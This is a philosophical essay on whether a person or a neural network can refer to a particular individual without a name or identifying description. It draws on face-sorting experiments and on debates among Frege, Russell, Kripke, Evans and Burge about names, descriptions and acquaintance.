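# Whether neural representations can identify a referent that the system cannot name

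## What does it mean to identify something without being able to name it?

Reference is the relation between a representation and the thing it is about. The name "Kyoto" refers to a city, and a thought about one's sister refers to her. Philosophers have studied reference mostly through language, because names are the clearest case of something that picks out one object. But people also seem to think about particular things they cannot name, such as a face they recognize but cannot place. Artificial neural networks, the trained programs that match faces and write text, might do something similar. They compute internal states while producing an answer, and one of those states might be about a particular object even though the program cannot output a name for it.

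Suppose a man looks through forty photographs of two women he has never met, twenty of each, taken over several years and in different lighting. He picks out every picture of one of the women, but he can't say who she is. When asked to describe her, he offers something like "dark hair, forties, narrow face", which also fits the other woman and many other people.

Jenkins and colleagues (2011) asked viewers to sort forty pictures of two people's faces into piles, one for each person they thought was shown. *Understanding face identification through within-person variability in appearance*, an overview of the research that followed, reports that viewers who did not know the faces made a median of 7.5 piles, and none of the 20 reached the correct answer of two. Viewers who knew the faces were almost perfect. Ali and Chien (2025), in *Within-person face recognition strongly correlates with objective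 face processing assessments*, repeated the task with 73 adults, using Taiwanese and Pakistani celebrities. Participants who did not know the celebrities averaged between 4.9 and 8.3 piles, depending on the group and the set of pictures, while those sorting celebrities from their own country averaged 2.8.

The man in the example is unusually good at identifying what he cannot name, but people do get better at it with exposure. In *The Role of Within-Person Variability in Forming Stable Face Representations*, Andrews and Burton (2013) found that viewers who had sorted photographs of strangers later matched those faces more accurately than new ones. The task did not require them to name anyone.

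### Thinking of someone, and thinking of whoever fits

The woman in the photographs is the *referent*, the thing in the world that a word, thought or internal state is about. A *proper name*, such as "Mount Kilimanjaro", is a simple expression that purports to refer to one particular thing. A *description* states a condition in general terms, and anything that meets the condition fits it. "A woman with dark hair" fits millions of people, but "the tallest woman in Lyon" fits at most one, so it can single someone out.

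A thought can reach a particular person through a description alone. Anyone can think that the shortest spy is a spy, to borrow an example from *Singular Reference Without Singular Thought*, without the faintest idea who that is. The thought concerns a real person only because somebody happens to fit. Philosophers call this a *descriptive thought*, and contrast it with a *singular thought*, which is about one particular object without picking it out as whatever fits. Goodman and Genone, in *Mental Files and Singular Thought*, use Barack Obama to show the difference. Write P for "is a 44th president of the United States", B for "was born in America" and o for Obama himself. The descriptive thought has the content

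∃x [P(x) ∧ ∀y (P(y) → y = x) ∧ B(x)]

which in words is: exactly one thing is a 44th president, and it was born in America. The singular thought has the content

B(o)

Because Barack Obama won the 2008 election, the truth of the descriptive content and the truth of B(o) both depend on his birthplace. If John McCain had won, the truth of the descriptive content would have depended on McCain's birthplace, but the truth of B(o) would still have depended on Obama's.

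Beyond this contrast there is little agreement about what a singular thought requires. The philosopher Kent Bach proposed in 1987 that a descriptive thought is about whatever object fits it, while a singular thought is about its object because the thinker has some real relation to it, such as having seen it. Critics answered with the example of the astronomer Leverrier, who introduced the name "Neptune" for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. He had no contact with the planet beyond this description, yet his later thoughts about it seem to have worked much like thoughts about a planet he had seen. Goodman and Genone settle on a less demanding definition that both camps can accept: a singular thought is about a particular object, and the thinker does not think of that object merely as the possessor of certain properties. They acknowledge that this definition is negative, so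 anyone who uses it must still explain how the thinker does think of the object.

The man in the stranger case lacks a description that he could have used to find the woman. He does have one that fits only her, "the woman in the pictures I just pulled out", but he could form it only after he had sorted the pictures, so it cannot explain how he sorted them.

### States inside a network

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another in a series of steps called *layers*. If the input is a photograph, the first list holds the brightness of each pixel. In the simplest designs, each number a layer computes is a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers, put through a simple rule such as "replace anything below zero with zero". A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time, over a very large number of examples, until the outputs are close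 to the desired ones. An *activation* is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one input.

If a layer computes 512 numbers, its activation for a photograph can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space, where the activations for two photographs may be close together or far apart. A network well trained on faces tends to produce nearby activations for photographs of the same person. This closeness alone doesn't establish what, if anything, the numbers stand for.

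Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the physical or numerical state, from its *content*, which is what that state is about. The vehicle of the printed word "Kyoto" is ink, and its content is a city. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that researchers studying the inner workings of networks often blur the two. They use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a single unit or a direction in activation space, and for something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Some engineers call any activation a "representation". In the stricter sense that Williams and colleagues adopt, a state is a representation only if its function is to carry information about something outside the system and so to drive suitable behaviour.

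Suppose a network's activations differ reliably between photographs of two women. The activation pattern for one of them is easy to identify, but it could represent that woman, anyone with a similarly shaped face, or a kind of studio lighting that recurs in her pictures. The difference in activations alone is compatible with all three.

### Four abilities that come apart

Discrimination, or telling one thing from another, is the least demanding ability. Block points out in *Just noticeable differences* that people with absolute pitch can identify perhaps 100 pitches but can tell many thousands apart. A system can even register a difference between two things without having a state that is about either one. When two guitar strings that are very slightly out of tune with each other are played together, the sound pulses between loud and soft. A listener can hear from the pulsing that the pitches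 differ, even though the strings sound the same when played separately.

Recognition also requires taking something to be the same one as before. This resembles a judgement but need not be one; Bertrand Russell's example was a horse returning to its stable. A viewer who put the forty photographs into forty piles would never confuse the two women, but would not have recognised either. Real viewers err in that direction. Ali and Chien's participants sorted unfamiliar faces into far too many piles but averaged only 0.2 to 2.2 errors in which they put one person in with the other. The same study also tested discrimination by asking people to circle small alterations to a face, such as a nose enlarged by a tenth. Scores on this test correlated only weakly with sorting (0.22, not significant after correction for multiple tests), whereas scores on a standard test of memory for new faces correlated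 with sorting at 0.61. That is some evidence that the abilities are distinct in people, but I would not rely on it, because the alteration test had only twelve items per version and the correlation with memory was strong mainly among participants who knew none of the celebrities.

Abid (2022), in *Recognition and the perception–cognition divide*, distinguishes recognising a particular thing from sorting it into a kind. In Abid's example, someone sees an animal run through the trees at dusk and makes out only a medium-sized creature with brownish fur. The viewer does not realise that it is a dog, but is sure that it is the same creature that ran there a day earlier. Recognition does not require remembering when or where the earlier sighting took place, but it does require more than keeping track of something over a few seconds, as when a cyclist passes behind a truck and comes out the other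 side. While all forty photographs lie on the table, the man may just be comparing one picture with another. He recognises the woman in Abid's sense if he sees a forty-first picture next month and registers that he has seen her before. Few people can do this reliably with a stranger. In one experiment in *Individual differences in eyewitness accuracy across multiple lineups of faces*, only 5% of observers made correct decisions across all six line-ups.

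Whether a machine can recognise anything depends partly on what "recognise" means. Abid places intuitions about face-recognition devices somewhere between taking the word literally and treating it as a figure of speech, as when people say a thermostat "knows" the temperature. An experimenter can still measure whether a device responds similarly to old and new pictures of one person, but what its internal state represents is a separate question.

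The ability to recognise something and the ability to describe it can each exist without the other. The philosopher Gareth Evans held that a person can identify the Speaker of the House of Representatives by recognition, with no corresponding description in mind. Someone can also describe a person as "the shortest spy" without being able to recognise him. Using a name may require neither ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) recounts Saul Kripke's example of people who know only that Richard Feynman was a physicist. They can use his name to ask who he is, though they could neither describe him uniquely nor pick him out of a crowd.

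### Three reasons for having no name

Most things have no name of their own. Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, observed that nobody names every sheep in a flock or every crow that flies overhead, because memory could not hold so many names and a name is useless for communication unless the listener also knows the thing. People, cities and rivers get names because speakers often need to mention them individually, and jockeys name horses for the same reason. If a system produces no name for a particular leaf, that is no evidence that it fails to represent the leaf. An experimenter has to establish that no name was available and then test identification with another response, such as matching or pointing.

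Abid describes an experiment by Brady and colleagues (2008) in which people looked at 2,500 pictures of objects for three seconds each, and later chose between an old picture and a picture of a different object of the same kind. They chose correctly 88% of the time, though they presumably had no proper names for the individual objects. But the correct answer was always the same picture they had seen, so they might have recognised the picture without recognising the object. Photographs of one person in different conditions therefore make a better test.

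The woman in the man's pile does have a name, but he never learned it. Ali and Chien's Taiwanese participants were in the same position with the Pakistani actors Danish Taimoor and Azfar Rehman. In such cases, the experimenter needs evidence about whether the person, or the network's training data, ever paired that name with that face. Some networks never learn any names, because they only output a score for how alike two faces are. It is also hard to isolate what a name contributes, because people who know a celebrity's name have usually seen the face many times. The advantage of Ali and Chien's familiar viewers could therefore come entirely from exposure.

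Sometimes a person has learned a name but cannot retrieve it, as in the tip-of-the-tongue state. To show this, an experimenter needs evidence that the name is still stored, such as the person having produced it last week, producing it after a hint, or picking it from a list. Picking from a list is weaker evidence because the person could guess correctly. A person who never learned the name may also say "I don't know", so that answer alone does not show whether the person lacks the name or cannot retrieve it.

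### Why a missing name shows less than a missing description

Suppose the man cannot name the woman but remembers her as the only passenger who boarded the night ferry at Dover on 3 March. That description fits only her, and he might be thinking of her by means of it, just as someone can think of the shortest spy by means of the description "the shortest spy". Showing that he cannot name her is therefore only weak evidence that reference is possible without descriptions. It would be much stronger evidence to show that he has no description that fits only her, but that is also much harder to establish, because people know things that they do not think to mention.

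A network's description of something need not consist of words. An activation might encode the distances between a woman's eyes, nose and mouth so precisely that only she fits, even if the network cannot put any of this into a sentence. The activation would still pick her out by description, as whoever has those measurements, and an identical twin, if she had one, would fit equally well. Showing that a network lacks the words therefore does not settle whether its state is about one woman or a type of face.

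The stranger case raises three questions. What would make a state of a person or a network be about this woman in particular? How could an experimenter test for that when asking "who is she?" gets no answer? And does a system need words, whether names or descriptions, to have such a state?

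## Can a name refer when its user has no description that fits?

The man with the forty photographs could pick out a woman but had no name for her. Philosophers of language have mostly studied the opposite case, in which someone has a name but knows almost nothing about its bearer. For example, someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist can still ask who he was. For much of the twentieth century, the leading theory of names implied that this person could not be asking about Feynman.

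### Names as shorthand for descriptions

The simplest account of a name, usually credited to John Stuart Mill, is that its meaning is just the thing it stands for. In 1892 the German logician Gottlob Frege pointed out a problem with this account. The Greeks used the name Hesperus for a bright body that appears in the west after sunset, and Phosphorus for one that appears in the east before dawn. Both are the planet Venus. If a name means only its bearer, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" should mean the same as "Hesperus is Hesperus", but only the first sentence states an astronomical discovery. Frege proposed that a name has a *sense* as well as a referent, and that the sense is the way the name presents the referent. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" present Venus in different ways, so a person can understand both names without knowing that they stand for the same planet.

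Scholars disagree about whether Frege took senses to be descriptions, but Bertrand Russell explicitly held that an ordinary name abbreviates a description. If "Hesperus" is short for "the bright body in the west after sunset" and "Phosphorus" for "the bright body in the east before dawn", then "Hesperus is Phosphorus" means that one body fits both descriptions, which someone has to discover by watching the sky. Russell also held that we can think of Bismarck only through some description, such as "the first chancellor of the German Empire", because we are not acquainted with the man himself (Sainsbury, 2025, *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*).

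*Descriptivism* is the view that a name refers to whatever best fits the descriptions its user associates with it. One version gives each name the meaning of a single description. But if "Aristotle" meant "the teacher of Alexander", Aristotle could not have failed to teach Alexander, and in fact he could have chosen other work. John Searle therefore replaced the single description with a cluster, so that Aristotle must have some of the properties people commonly attribute to him, but no particular one.

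Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from January 1970, restated the cluster theory as a list of theses so that he could attack them one at a time. Write φ₁, …, φₙ for the properties that a speaker believes the bearer of a name to have, and give each a weight w according to how much it matters. Let φᵢ(y) be 1 if the object y has the property φᵢ and 0 if it does not. If "most" means more than half of the total weight, the name refers to y when y is the only object for which

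Σ wᵢ φᵢ(y) > ½ Σ wᵢ

Suppose a speaker believes that Aristotle studied under Plato (weight 1), taught Alexander (weight 1) and wrote the *Nicomachean Ethics* (weight 3). If somebody else turns out to have taught Alexander, Aristotle still scores 4 out of 5 and the name still refers to him. If the vote has no single winner, the name does not refer. Kripke also required that the properties not presuppose the reference they are meant to explain. For example, a man who decides to use "Glunk" for the man he calls "Glunk" has not picked out anybody.

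Kripke's best-known objection to descriptivism is that Aristotle might have done none of the things he is famous for, so having done most or even some of them cannot be part of what his name means. Soames notes that Kripke distinguished a strong descriptivism, on which descriptions give a name's meaning, from a weaker one, on which they only fix its referent. The objection counts only against the strong view, so it does not settle whether a name can refer when its user has no description that fits. The London police could have used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders and still said that Jack might never have killed anyone. The description would have settled whom they were talking about, and the name would then have referred to that man whatever he might have done. Refuting the weaker view takes different counterexamples, in which the speaker's descriptions pick out nobody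 or the wrong person.

### Speakers who know too little

Most people who use the name "Cicero" think of him as a famous Roman orator, but they don't suppose that Rome had only one. Similarly, an ordinary person can say no more about Feynman than about Murray Gell-Mann, another leading physicist of the time. The cluster theory implies that this person's use of "Feynman" refers to nobody, because the descriptions they associate with the name fit both men equally well. Kripke thinks the person is clearly using it as a name for Feynman.

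Even speakers who seem to have an identifying description often have a circular one. Someone may say that Einstein was the man who discovered the theory of relativity and, when asked what that theory is, answer "Einstein's theory". Another speaker knows that Cicero denounced Catiline and knows nothing else about Catiline. His description amounts to one person having denounced another, which is true of many pairs of people.

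Putnam made a similar argument about common nouns. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and his concepts of the two trees were the same, yet when he used the words, "elm" applied to elms and "beech" to beeches. To rule out a hidden difference in his mind, he imagined a planet where people have swapped the two words and where a molecule-for-molecule copy of him lives. The copy is in exactly the same psychological state when he says "elm", but he means beeches, because the community around him uses the word differently. Some people in each community can recognise the trees, and the others rely on them. Putnam called this the *division of linguistic labour*. It also allows someone buying a gold ring to talk about gold without knowing how to test for it.

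Keith Donnellan reached much the same conclusion in *Proper Names and Identifying Descriptions* (1970), where he argued against the principle that a speaker who uses a name must be able to supply a set of descriptions that identifies its bearer. In one of his examples, a child's parents wake her during a party and introduce her to a guest called Tom, who says a few words to her. Later she says "Tom is a nice man", but she can't describe him except as someone who was at a party. Donnellan thought she had still said something about Tom. Her case is more extreme than Feynman's because she can no longer even recognise Tom by sight, whereas the man with the photographs can still recognise his stranger.

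### Speakers who are wrong

A descriptivist might answer that these speakers refer only in a second-rate way, and that a well-informed speaker does refer by description. Kripke replied with a case in which a speaker's description fits exactly one person, who is not the bearer of the name. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic (roughly, that no suitable list of axioms can prove every truth about the whole numbers). Suppose that a man named Schmidt actually did the work, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. Schmidt then satisfies the description. If descriptivism were right, people who knew only this about Gödel would have been talking about Schmidt all along, but Kripke says that we "simply are not".

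The story is invented, but similar mistakes are common. Many people associate Giuseppe Peano with the axioms for the natural numbers, but Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first. Even so, these people are not referring to Dedekind when they say "Peano". Kripke also used to hear that Einstein's great achievement was inventing the atomic bomb. That description may fit no one, since perhaps nobody deserves to be called the bomb's inventor. Biblical scholars hold that Jonah was a real person, although they doubt that any prophet was swallowed by a fish. Donnellan's example was Thales, whom we know as the Greek philosopher who held that everything is water. Donnellan imagined that the ancient writers were misreporting a well-digger who held no such view, and that a hermit of whom no record survives did hold it. He denied that our name "Thales" would then refer to the hermit,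 who has nothing to do with our use of it.

A descriptivist can point out that speakers sometimes seem to use a name to mean whoever did what its bearer is credited with. "Gödel used a diagonal argument at this step" sounds true even in the Schmidt story, because the speaker is mainly interested in whoever wrote the proof. Kripke compared this to seeing Jones in the distance, taking him for Smith and saying that Smith is raking the leaves. The speaker has, in a sense, referred to Jones, but "Smith" has not become a name for Jones, and the speaker will take the remark back on learning who was raking.

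These arguments rest on judgements about imaginary cases, and not everyone makes the same judgements. In 2004 Edouard Machery and colleagues gave a version of the Gödel story to students in New Jersey and Hong Kong. The American students were more likely to say, as Kripke did, that the name refers to Gödel, while the Hong Kong students tended to say it refers to Schmidt. This weakens the argument from error as a claim about how all speakers use names, but it weakens the argument from ignorance less. Someone who thinks that "Gödel" would refer to Schmidt still has to explain how a person who can't tell Feynman from Gell-Mann can ask about one of them.

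### Borrowing a name

In Kripke's account, a speaker with no description that fits Feynman can still refer to him through the history of the name. Feynman's parents name him as a baby and talk about him to their friends, other people meet him, and the name spreads from speaker to speaker until someone overhears it in a market. That person refers to Feynman because a chain of uses leads back to him, even if the person doesn't know what the chain is. Devitt, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), calls this borrowing and adds that speakers need not remember whom they borrowed from.

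Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, gives the example of a dog that his parents adopted and named Randy. They passed the name on to him and to others. If Randy became famous online and a typing error changed the name to "Candy", later fans who used "Candy" would still be talking about the same dog.

Hearing a name is not enough to be able to refer to its bearer. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark has a causal connection to the emperor, but he isn't referring to the emperor when he calls the aardvark. Kripke therefore required the person who learns a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. Even this may not be sufficient. Suppose a teacher tells her class that "George Smith" once squared the circle, having picked the name at random, and she happens to have a neighbour called George Smith. It is doubtful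 that the pupils now have a false belief about the neighbour. Similarly, children's use of "Santa Claus" may go back to a historical saint, but they are probably not talking about him. Kripke acknowledged these gaps and said that he was offering a better picture than descriptivism, not a set of necessary and sufficient conditions.

The causal account must also address the problem that Frege's senses solved. Kripke answers that a speaker may use both "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" for Venus but be unable to tell from the names alone that they lead back to the same planet, and so has to find out by observation. That explains the speaker's ignorance but leaves open whether the two names differ in meaning. Many philosophers accept that they don't. Devitt suggests explaining a name's meaning by the kind of causal chain behind it, which would let two names for one planet differ in meaning without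 bringing descriptions back.

### How "Madagascar" moved

Gareth Evans argued in 1973 that a name does not always refer to whatever stood at the start of its chain, because its reference can change by mistake. His example was "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard the word from sailors, misunderstood them, and passed it on as the name of a large island. He meant to use the word as they did, and his readers meant to use it as he did, so every link seems to preserve the reference. Yet the word now refers to the island.

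Burgess (2014), however, in *Madagascar revisited*, places the decisive shift in the sixteenth century, well after Polo. The example would support the argument even if it were invented, because such a mistake could easily happen. Evans also imagined a nurse accidentally switching two babies, so that everyone goes on to call the wrong one Jack.

Devitt responds that a name is tied to its bearer not only at the first naming but also each time someone uses it in the bearer's presence, as a person's friends and relatives do thousands of times. Once sailors and settlers had stood on the island and called it Madagascar for long enough, those ties outweighed the old ones to the mainland. Sainsbury says instead that no name changed its bearer. In his view, people who thought they were using the old name had accidentally started a new one with the same spelling, much as the "David" in "David Hume"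 and the "David" in "David Kaplan" are different names spelled the same way.

Michaelson agrees that somebody started a new practice without intending to, and asks who it was. Polo had never seen the island and could not have described it well enough to identify it. The Portuguese captain Diogo Dias reached it around 1500 after a storm. In Michaelson's slightly simplified version, Dias looked at his map and concluded that this must be Madagascar. Michaelson leans towards Dias because Dias connected the word with the island by seeing it. He adds that a use can count as the start of a practice only in retrospect. If nobody had followed Dias, his use of the name would have been a simple mistake.

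All three replies keep the causal account, but they make reference depend on later contact with the thing as well as on the word's first use. This contact can conflict with the speaker's intention to use the word as his sources do.

### What the first speaker points at

A chain starts with the person who first gave the name, often by pointing. But a person who points at a dog and says "this is Randy" is also pointing at the dog's head, its coat, and the current part of its life. The speaker is causally connected to all of these, so the causal connection alone does not seem to determine which one the name refers to. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker seems to have to name the thing *as* a dog, or at least as an animal.

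In Putnam's account of how to teach the word "water", the teacher points to a glass and says "this liquid is water". The word "liquid" specifies the sort of thing meant, so the learner doesn't take "water" to mean the glass. "Water" then applies to whatever is the same liquid as most of what the community calls water. If the glass turns out to contain gin, the teacher will withdraw the lesson.

Some general idea probably enters at the first naming, and Kripke allowed that naming by pointing might count as naming by description. This concedes less than it seems to, because "animal" fits billions of things and could not single out one dog. The speaker does that by seeing the dog and pointing at it, while the general term determines which of the overlapping things in that direction gets the name. Someone who later learns the name from other speakers may not need even this general idea, although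 philosophers disagree about whether a person could borrow a name while being wrong about what sort of thing it stands for.

### "Whoever my sources call Feynman"

Descriptivists noticed that they could put the causal story into a description. The man in the market may know nothing about Feynman's physics, but he could think of him as "whoever the people I got this name from call Feynman". That description fits only one man, and a similar description correctly picks out Gödel. David Lewis and others have defended versions of this position, known as *causal descriptivism*.

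In his lectures, Kripke argues that "the man to whom people commonly attribute the incompleteness proof" cannot fix the referent of "Gödel" if everybody relies on that description. The community would then attribute the proof to the man to whom it attributes the proof, which doesn't identify anyone. Peter Strawson had suggested that each speaker could avoid this circle by relying on another speaker. If Ana means whoever Ben calls Gödel, Ben means whoever Carla calls Gödel, and Carla has met him, there is no circle, but there would be one if Carla relied on Ana. Relying on other speakers therefore works only if somebody's reference rests on something else, such as having met the man.

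Ana may have forgotten that she got the name from Ben, or may misremember. Kripke imagines a speaker who learned "Cicero" from people talking about the orator but now believes he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. Under Strawson's rule, he would refer to the spy. A causal descriptivist can avoid this with the description "whoever my actual sources call Cicero", which doesn't mention Jones. But this description gets every case right only because it builds in the causal theory's answer. Robert Nozick remarked to Kripke that any successful theory of reference could be turned into a description this way, if it could be stated without the notion of reference. Kripke replied that such a description would be completely different from the sort Frege, Russell and Searle had in mind.

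Some speakers probably also lack the description that causal descriptivism requires. Donnellan's child can talk about Tom, but to think of him as "the man my parents call Tom" in the required way, she would need the ideas of a name, of other people using it for somebody, and of having got it from them. Small children use names well before there is much reason to credit them with these ideas. A causal descriptivist can reply that her knowledge is tacit and shows in what she does, for example if she accepts the correction when her mother tells her that the man was called Tim. But a habit of following her mother's usage may be enough to explain that. Kripke's own account has a milder form of this problem, because it requires the learner to intend to keep the reference she was given. Devitt's account requires less of her, because it is enough that the causal links exist.

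Causal descriptivism is therefore not circular, and it may well describe what a reflective adult would say if asked whom he meant by "Feynman". But that doesn't show that the description is what connects him to Feynman. Two speakers could have the same description in mind, word for word, and refer to different people because they got the name from different sources.

### Names that start from a description

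Some names do get their referent from a description. Chrisley's *Singular Terms and Reference* discusses one that Evans introduced by stipulation: "Let us call whoever invented the zip 'Julius'." Anyone who accepts this can say that Julius was probably good with his hands without having met him, heard of him under another name, or had any dealings with him. Evans called such terms *descriptive names*.

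"Neptune" would be a real case of a name introduced by description if Leverrier chose it before anyone had seen the planet, and Kripke offers the example only on that condition. Leverrier could then have known without looking that if a planet was disturbing Uranus, it was Neptune. He could also have said that Neptune might have been knocked off course a million years earlier and caused no disturbances. If this is how it happened, descriptivism is right about the first naming. Later speakers picked up the name from others, and many now use it without knowing that Uranus had anything to do with it.

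A descriptive name can also fail to refer. If a committee invented the zip, there is no Julius, although, as Sainsbury points out, the name is still intelligible. Leverrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but there was no such planet. Only the description determines what such a name refers to, so if nothing fits it, no history of contact can supply a referent. "Jonah", by contrast, can still refer to a man through such a history, even though the descriptions associated with the name may all be false.

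### What the word contributes

The arguments from ignorance and error make a good case that a speaker can refer to a particular person without an identifying description of him. But in all of them the speaker has a word for the referent. The man in the market knows Feynman and Gell-Mann only as famous physicists, and he can ask about one and not the other because he has a name for each, with its own history. If he forgets both names and is left with the thought "some famous physicist", these arguments give no reason to think it is about Feynman. Likewise, if Putnam forgot the word "elm" and had only the thought "some kind of large tree", nothing would connect him with elms in particular.

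Evans went further and held that the man in the market does not think about Feynman even though he has the name, because using a name to refer to someone requires less than thinking about him does. Sainsbury disagrees, because a student who learns "David Hume" in a lecture and intends to refer to Hume with it is already thinking about Hume. On either view, the name connects these speakers to a man they have never met. The man with the photographs has seen the woman's face but has not learned a name for her from anyone.

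## What ties a thought to one object when there is no word for it?

The man with the photographs has no name for the woman, so he can be thinking about her in particular only if something he has seen or remembers connects him to her.

Russell held that thought about particular things always rests on a more basic connection of this sort. He called it *acquaintance*, meaning direct awareness of a thing without inference or reliance on any truths about it. As Bell (2023) explains in *Singular Thought*, Russell required a thinker to be acquainted with everything a thought contained, and held that nobody could be acquainted with a thing while able to doubt that it existed. These requirements limit acquaintance to a person's own sensations, general qualities such as redness, and perhaps the self.

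*Singular Thought* (Recanati 2009) attributes this retreat to cases of mistaken identity. Suppose a climber believes that Mont Blanc is 4,000 metres high. She looks up at a peak and judges it to be lower than that, not realising it is Mont Blanc. She is mistaken but not irrational. Yet if each belief consisted of the mountain and a height, she would be believing and disbelieving the same thing. Russell therefore denied that the mountain itself is part of either belief. One is about whatever mountain she is looking at, and the other is about whatever mountain people call "Mont Blanc". But people can make this kind of mistake about nearly anything they see, so Russell came to treat nearly all thought about the world as descriptive.

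Recanati takes his remedy from Frege. The climber encounters one mountain in two ways, and a way of encountering something need not be a description of it, since seeing it also counts. She can therefore be in direct contact with Mont Blanc without realising which mountain it is. Philosophers today usually use "acquaintance" to mean this looser relation, which, as Goodman and Genone note, can come through perception, memory or a chain of communication.

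### An exact copy elsewhere in the universe

P. F. Strawson argued in *Individuals* (1959) that descriptions alone could not pick things out. Someone may know for certain that only one person in their part of the universe fits a description, but another part could contain an exact copy of that person, who would fit it too. Adding detail about the person or their surroundings does not help, because the copy and its surroundings could match that detail as well.

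In Bell's reconstruction, the argument starts from the fact that people pick out particular things. If everything they thought and said were purely general, built out of properties alone, they could not do this, given that wholesale duplication is possible. So some of what they think and say is not purely general.

The middle step does not follow, because a description that might have fitted two things can still fit exactly one. If the universe contains no duplicates, purely general thoughts could pick things out, although nobody could be sure of it. The argument works better if the duplicate exists, say a woman in a galaxy beyond the reach of any telescope who is exactly like Clara's sister and has an exactly similar life. If Clara's thoughts were purely general, they would then fail to pick out either woman. It is hard to believe that Clara has never had a thought about her own sister because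 of what a distant galaxy contains. Something other than fit must make Clara's thoughts about her sister, and the obvious candidate is that Clara has met her.

Strawson's solution, as Bayne (2005) describes it in *Strawson and the "Space" of Sound*, was to keep descriptions but link them to something the speaker can point at. *Transcendental response* (2022), a course handout, gives the example of a listener who knows nothing about music and thinks of Mahler as the composer of "that music now playing". Even if a distant double of Mahler wrote a symphony just like it, the description still picks out Mahler, because the double did not write the one playing in this room.

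The duplicate argument does not rule out every form of descriptivism. A descriptivist who allows descriptions such as "the woman I am looking at" or "whoever my sources call Feynman" can accept the argument, because these descriptions contain a word that points ("I" or "my"). But the pointing word cannot stand for a purely general description, because the duplicate would fit that description too.

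### Evans and the steel balls

Gareth Evans agreed that contact with an object matters, but he denied that it is enough. His book *The Varieties of Reference*, published posthumously in 1982, defends what he called *Russell's Principle*, that a person can think about an object only if they know which object it is. Evans took this to mean being able to distinguish the object from all other things. *Understanding Evans* (Grush, 2018) quotes three conditions, each of which he considered sufficient: perceiving the object now, being able to recognise it if presented with it, or knowing facts that distinguish it.

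In the case of perception, location does most of the work. At any moment, a statue differs from everything else in being a statue at a certain place. Someone who looks at it and thinks "this is marble" need not know its coordinates but, according to Evans, must know what it would be for an identity of the following form to be true:

this = the G at π, t

Here G is a sort of thing, π is a place and t is a time. John Campbell objects that people can think about a thing they see even when they are wrong about where it is. In his example, someone sees a tomato in an angled mirror and takes it to be where another, identical tomato lies, but can still think about the tomato they see. Grush replies that Evans requires only an ability to find out where the thing is. The viewer has this ability, because they can reach out, discover the mirror and work out where the tomato is.

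In Evans's best-known case, a man once saw two indistinguishable steel balls and has since forgotten one of them completely. His memory comes from the other ball, but he cannot see it now, could not pick it out if shown both, and everything he knows about it is also true of the forgotten one. Evans concluded that the man cannot think about the ball his memory comes from.

The opposing view is what Evans called the *photograph model*. A photograph is of one twin and not the other because of who stood in front of the camera, and on this model a mental state is about whatever caused it in the right way. Evans accepted the point about photographs. He wrote the content of a picture of a red ball on a yellow square as

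Red(x) ∧ Ball(x) ∧ Yellow(y) ∧ Square(y) ∧ OnTopOf(x, y)

The letters x and y are blanks, so any red ball on any yellow square would fit. But the picture is *of* one particular ball, because that is the ball we would compare it with to check whether the camera worked. Grush compares this to a witness who saw one gangster hand money to another and writes "X handed the loot to Y". The statement fits many handovers, but only the one the witness saw can show whether the witness is reliable. Evans thought that a mental state could be *of* an object in this way without enabling its owner to think about the object.

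Many philosophers believed that causal contact with an object is sufficient for thinking about it. According to Grush, Evans thought they had conflated two findings. Kripke had shown that the right causal history is sufficient for a name to refer, and others had shown that causal contact is often necessary for a thought to be about something. Neither shows that contact is sufficient for thought. A person can repeat a sentence in a language they do not understand, and the names in it will still refer, but the person has not thought about anyone.

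Evans also explained why we are strongly tempted to say that the man is thinking of the ball he remembers. In his example, a visitor to an office says he would like to register a complaint, and the receptionist tells him that he wants to see Mr X. The visitor has never heard of Mr X and may have expected to fill in a form. The receptionist credits him with a desire about Mr X because she knows what he is trying to do and who could help him do it. Likewise, anyone who hears about the steel balls knows that the man is trying to think about the source of his memory, and so credits him with doing so.

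This would explain the temptation if Evans were right, but it gives no reason to think that he is. Sainsbury thinks the steel balls case counts against Evans. It is natural to say that the man is thinking about the ball he remembers, and it differs from the others in being the only one he remembers. Evans rules this out by assuming that the man would not think of it as the ball his memory comes from. If the man did reflect on where his memory came from, he would immediately pass Evans's test by description. It seems odd that whether his memory is about that ball should depend on whether he has reflected on its source.

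Sainsbury also asks how hard the test is. Someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist surely knows what it would be for Feynman to be the person standing in front of him. If that is enough, almost everyone passes, including people Evans meant to exclude. Otherwise, Evans must say what more he requires, and he admitted that he had no general account of knowing what it would be for something to be true. *Discriminatory Capacities, Russell's Principle, and the Importance of Losing Sight of Objects* (2017) is more sympathetic. It concedes that Evans has few followers but argues that critics have misread him, because he did not introduce the principle to explain what fixes reference. If that is right, a causal connection could settle which object a thought is about, and the principle would concern what a person must be able to do to have the thought at all.

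### Contact without knowing which

Tyler Burge proposed a looser condition in 1977. A belief is *de re* (Latin for "about the thing") if the believer's relation to the object depends on context and not only on concepts. In his example, someone sees a man approaching through swirling fog and believes that the man is wearing a red cap. The observer can't see him well enough to describe him uniquely and may not be able to specify his position. The belief is still about him because he is the one the observer is looking at.

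In later work, Burge criticized Evans directly, arguing that Kripke and Donnellan had shown that thinkers need no identifying knowledge. Grush answers that their examples concern names and so do not bear on a claim about thought. Burge also objected that Evans ties perceptual belief to the interpretation of speech, even though psychologists attribute such beliefs to animals and to children who cannot yet speak. Grush replies that Evans's remarks about interpretation concern the people who attribute beliefs, not the ones who have them. Both replies seem fair as readings of Evans, but neither resolves the case of the man in the fog.

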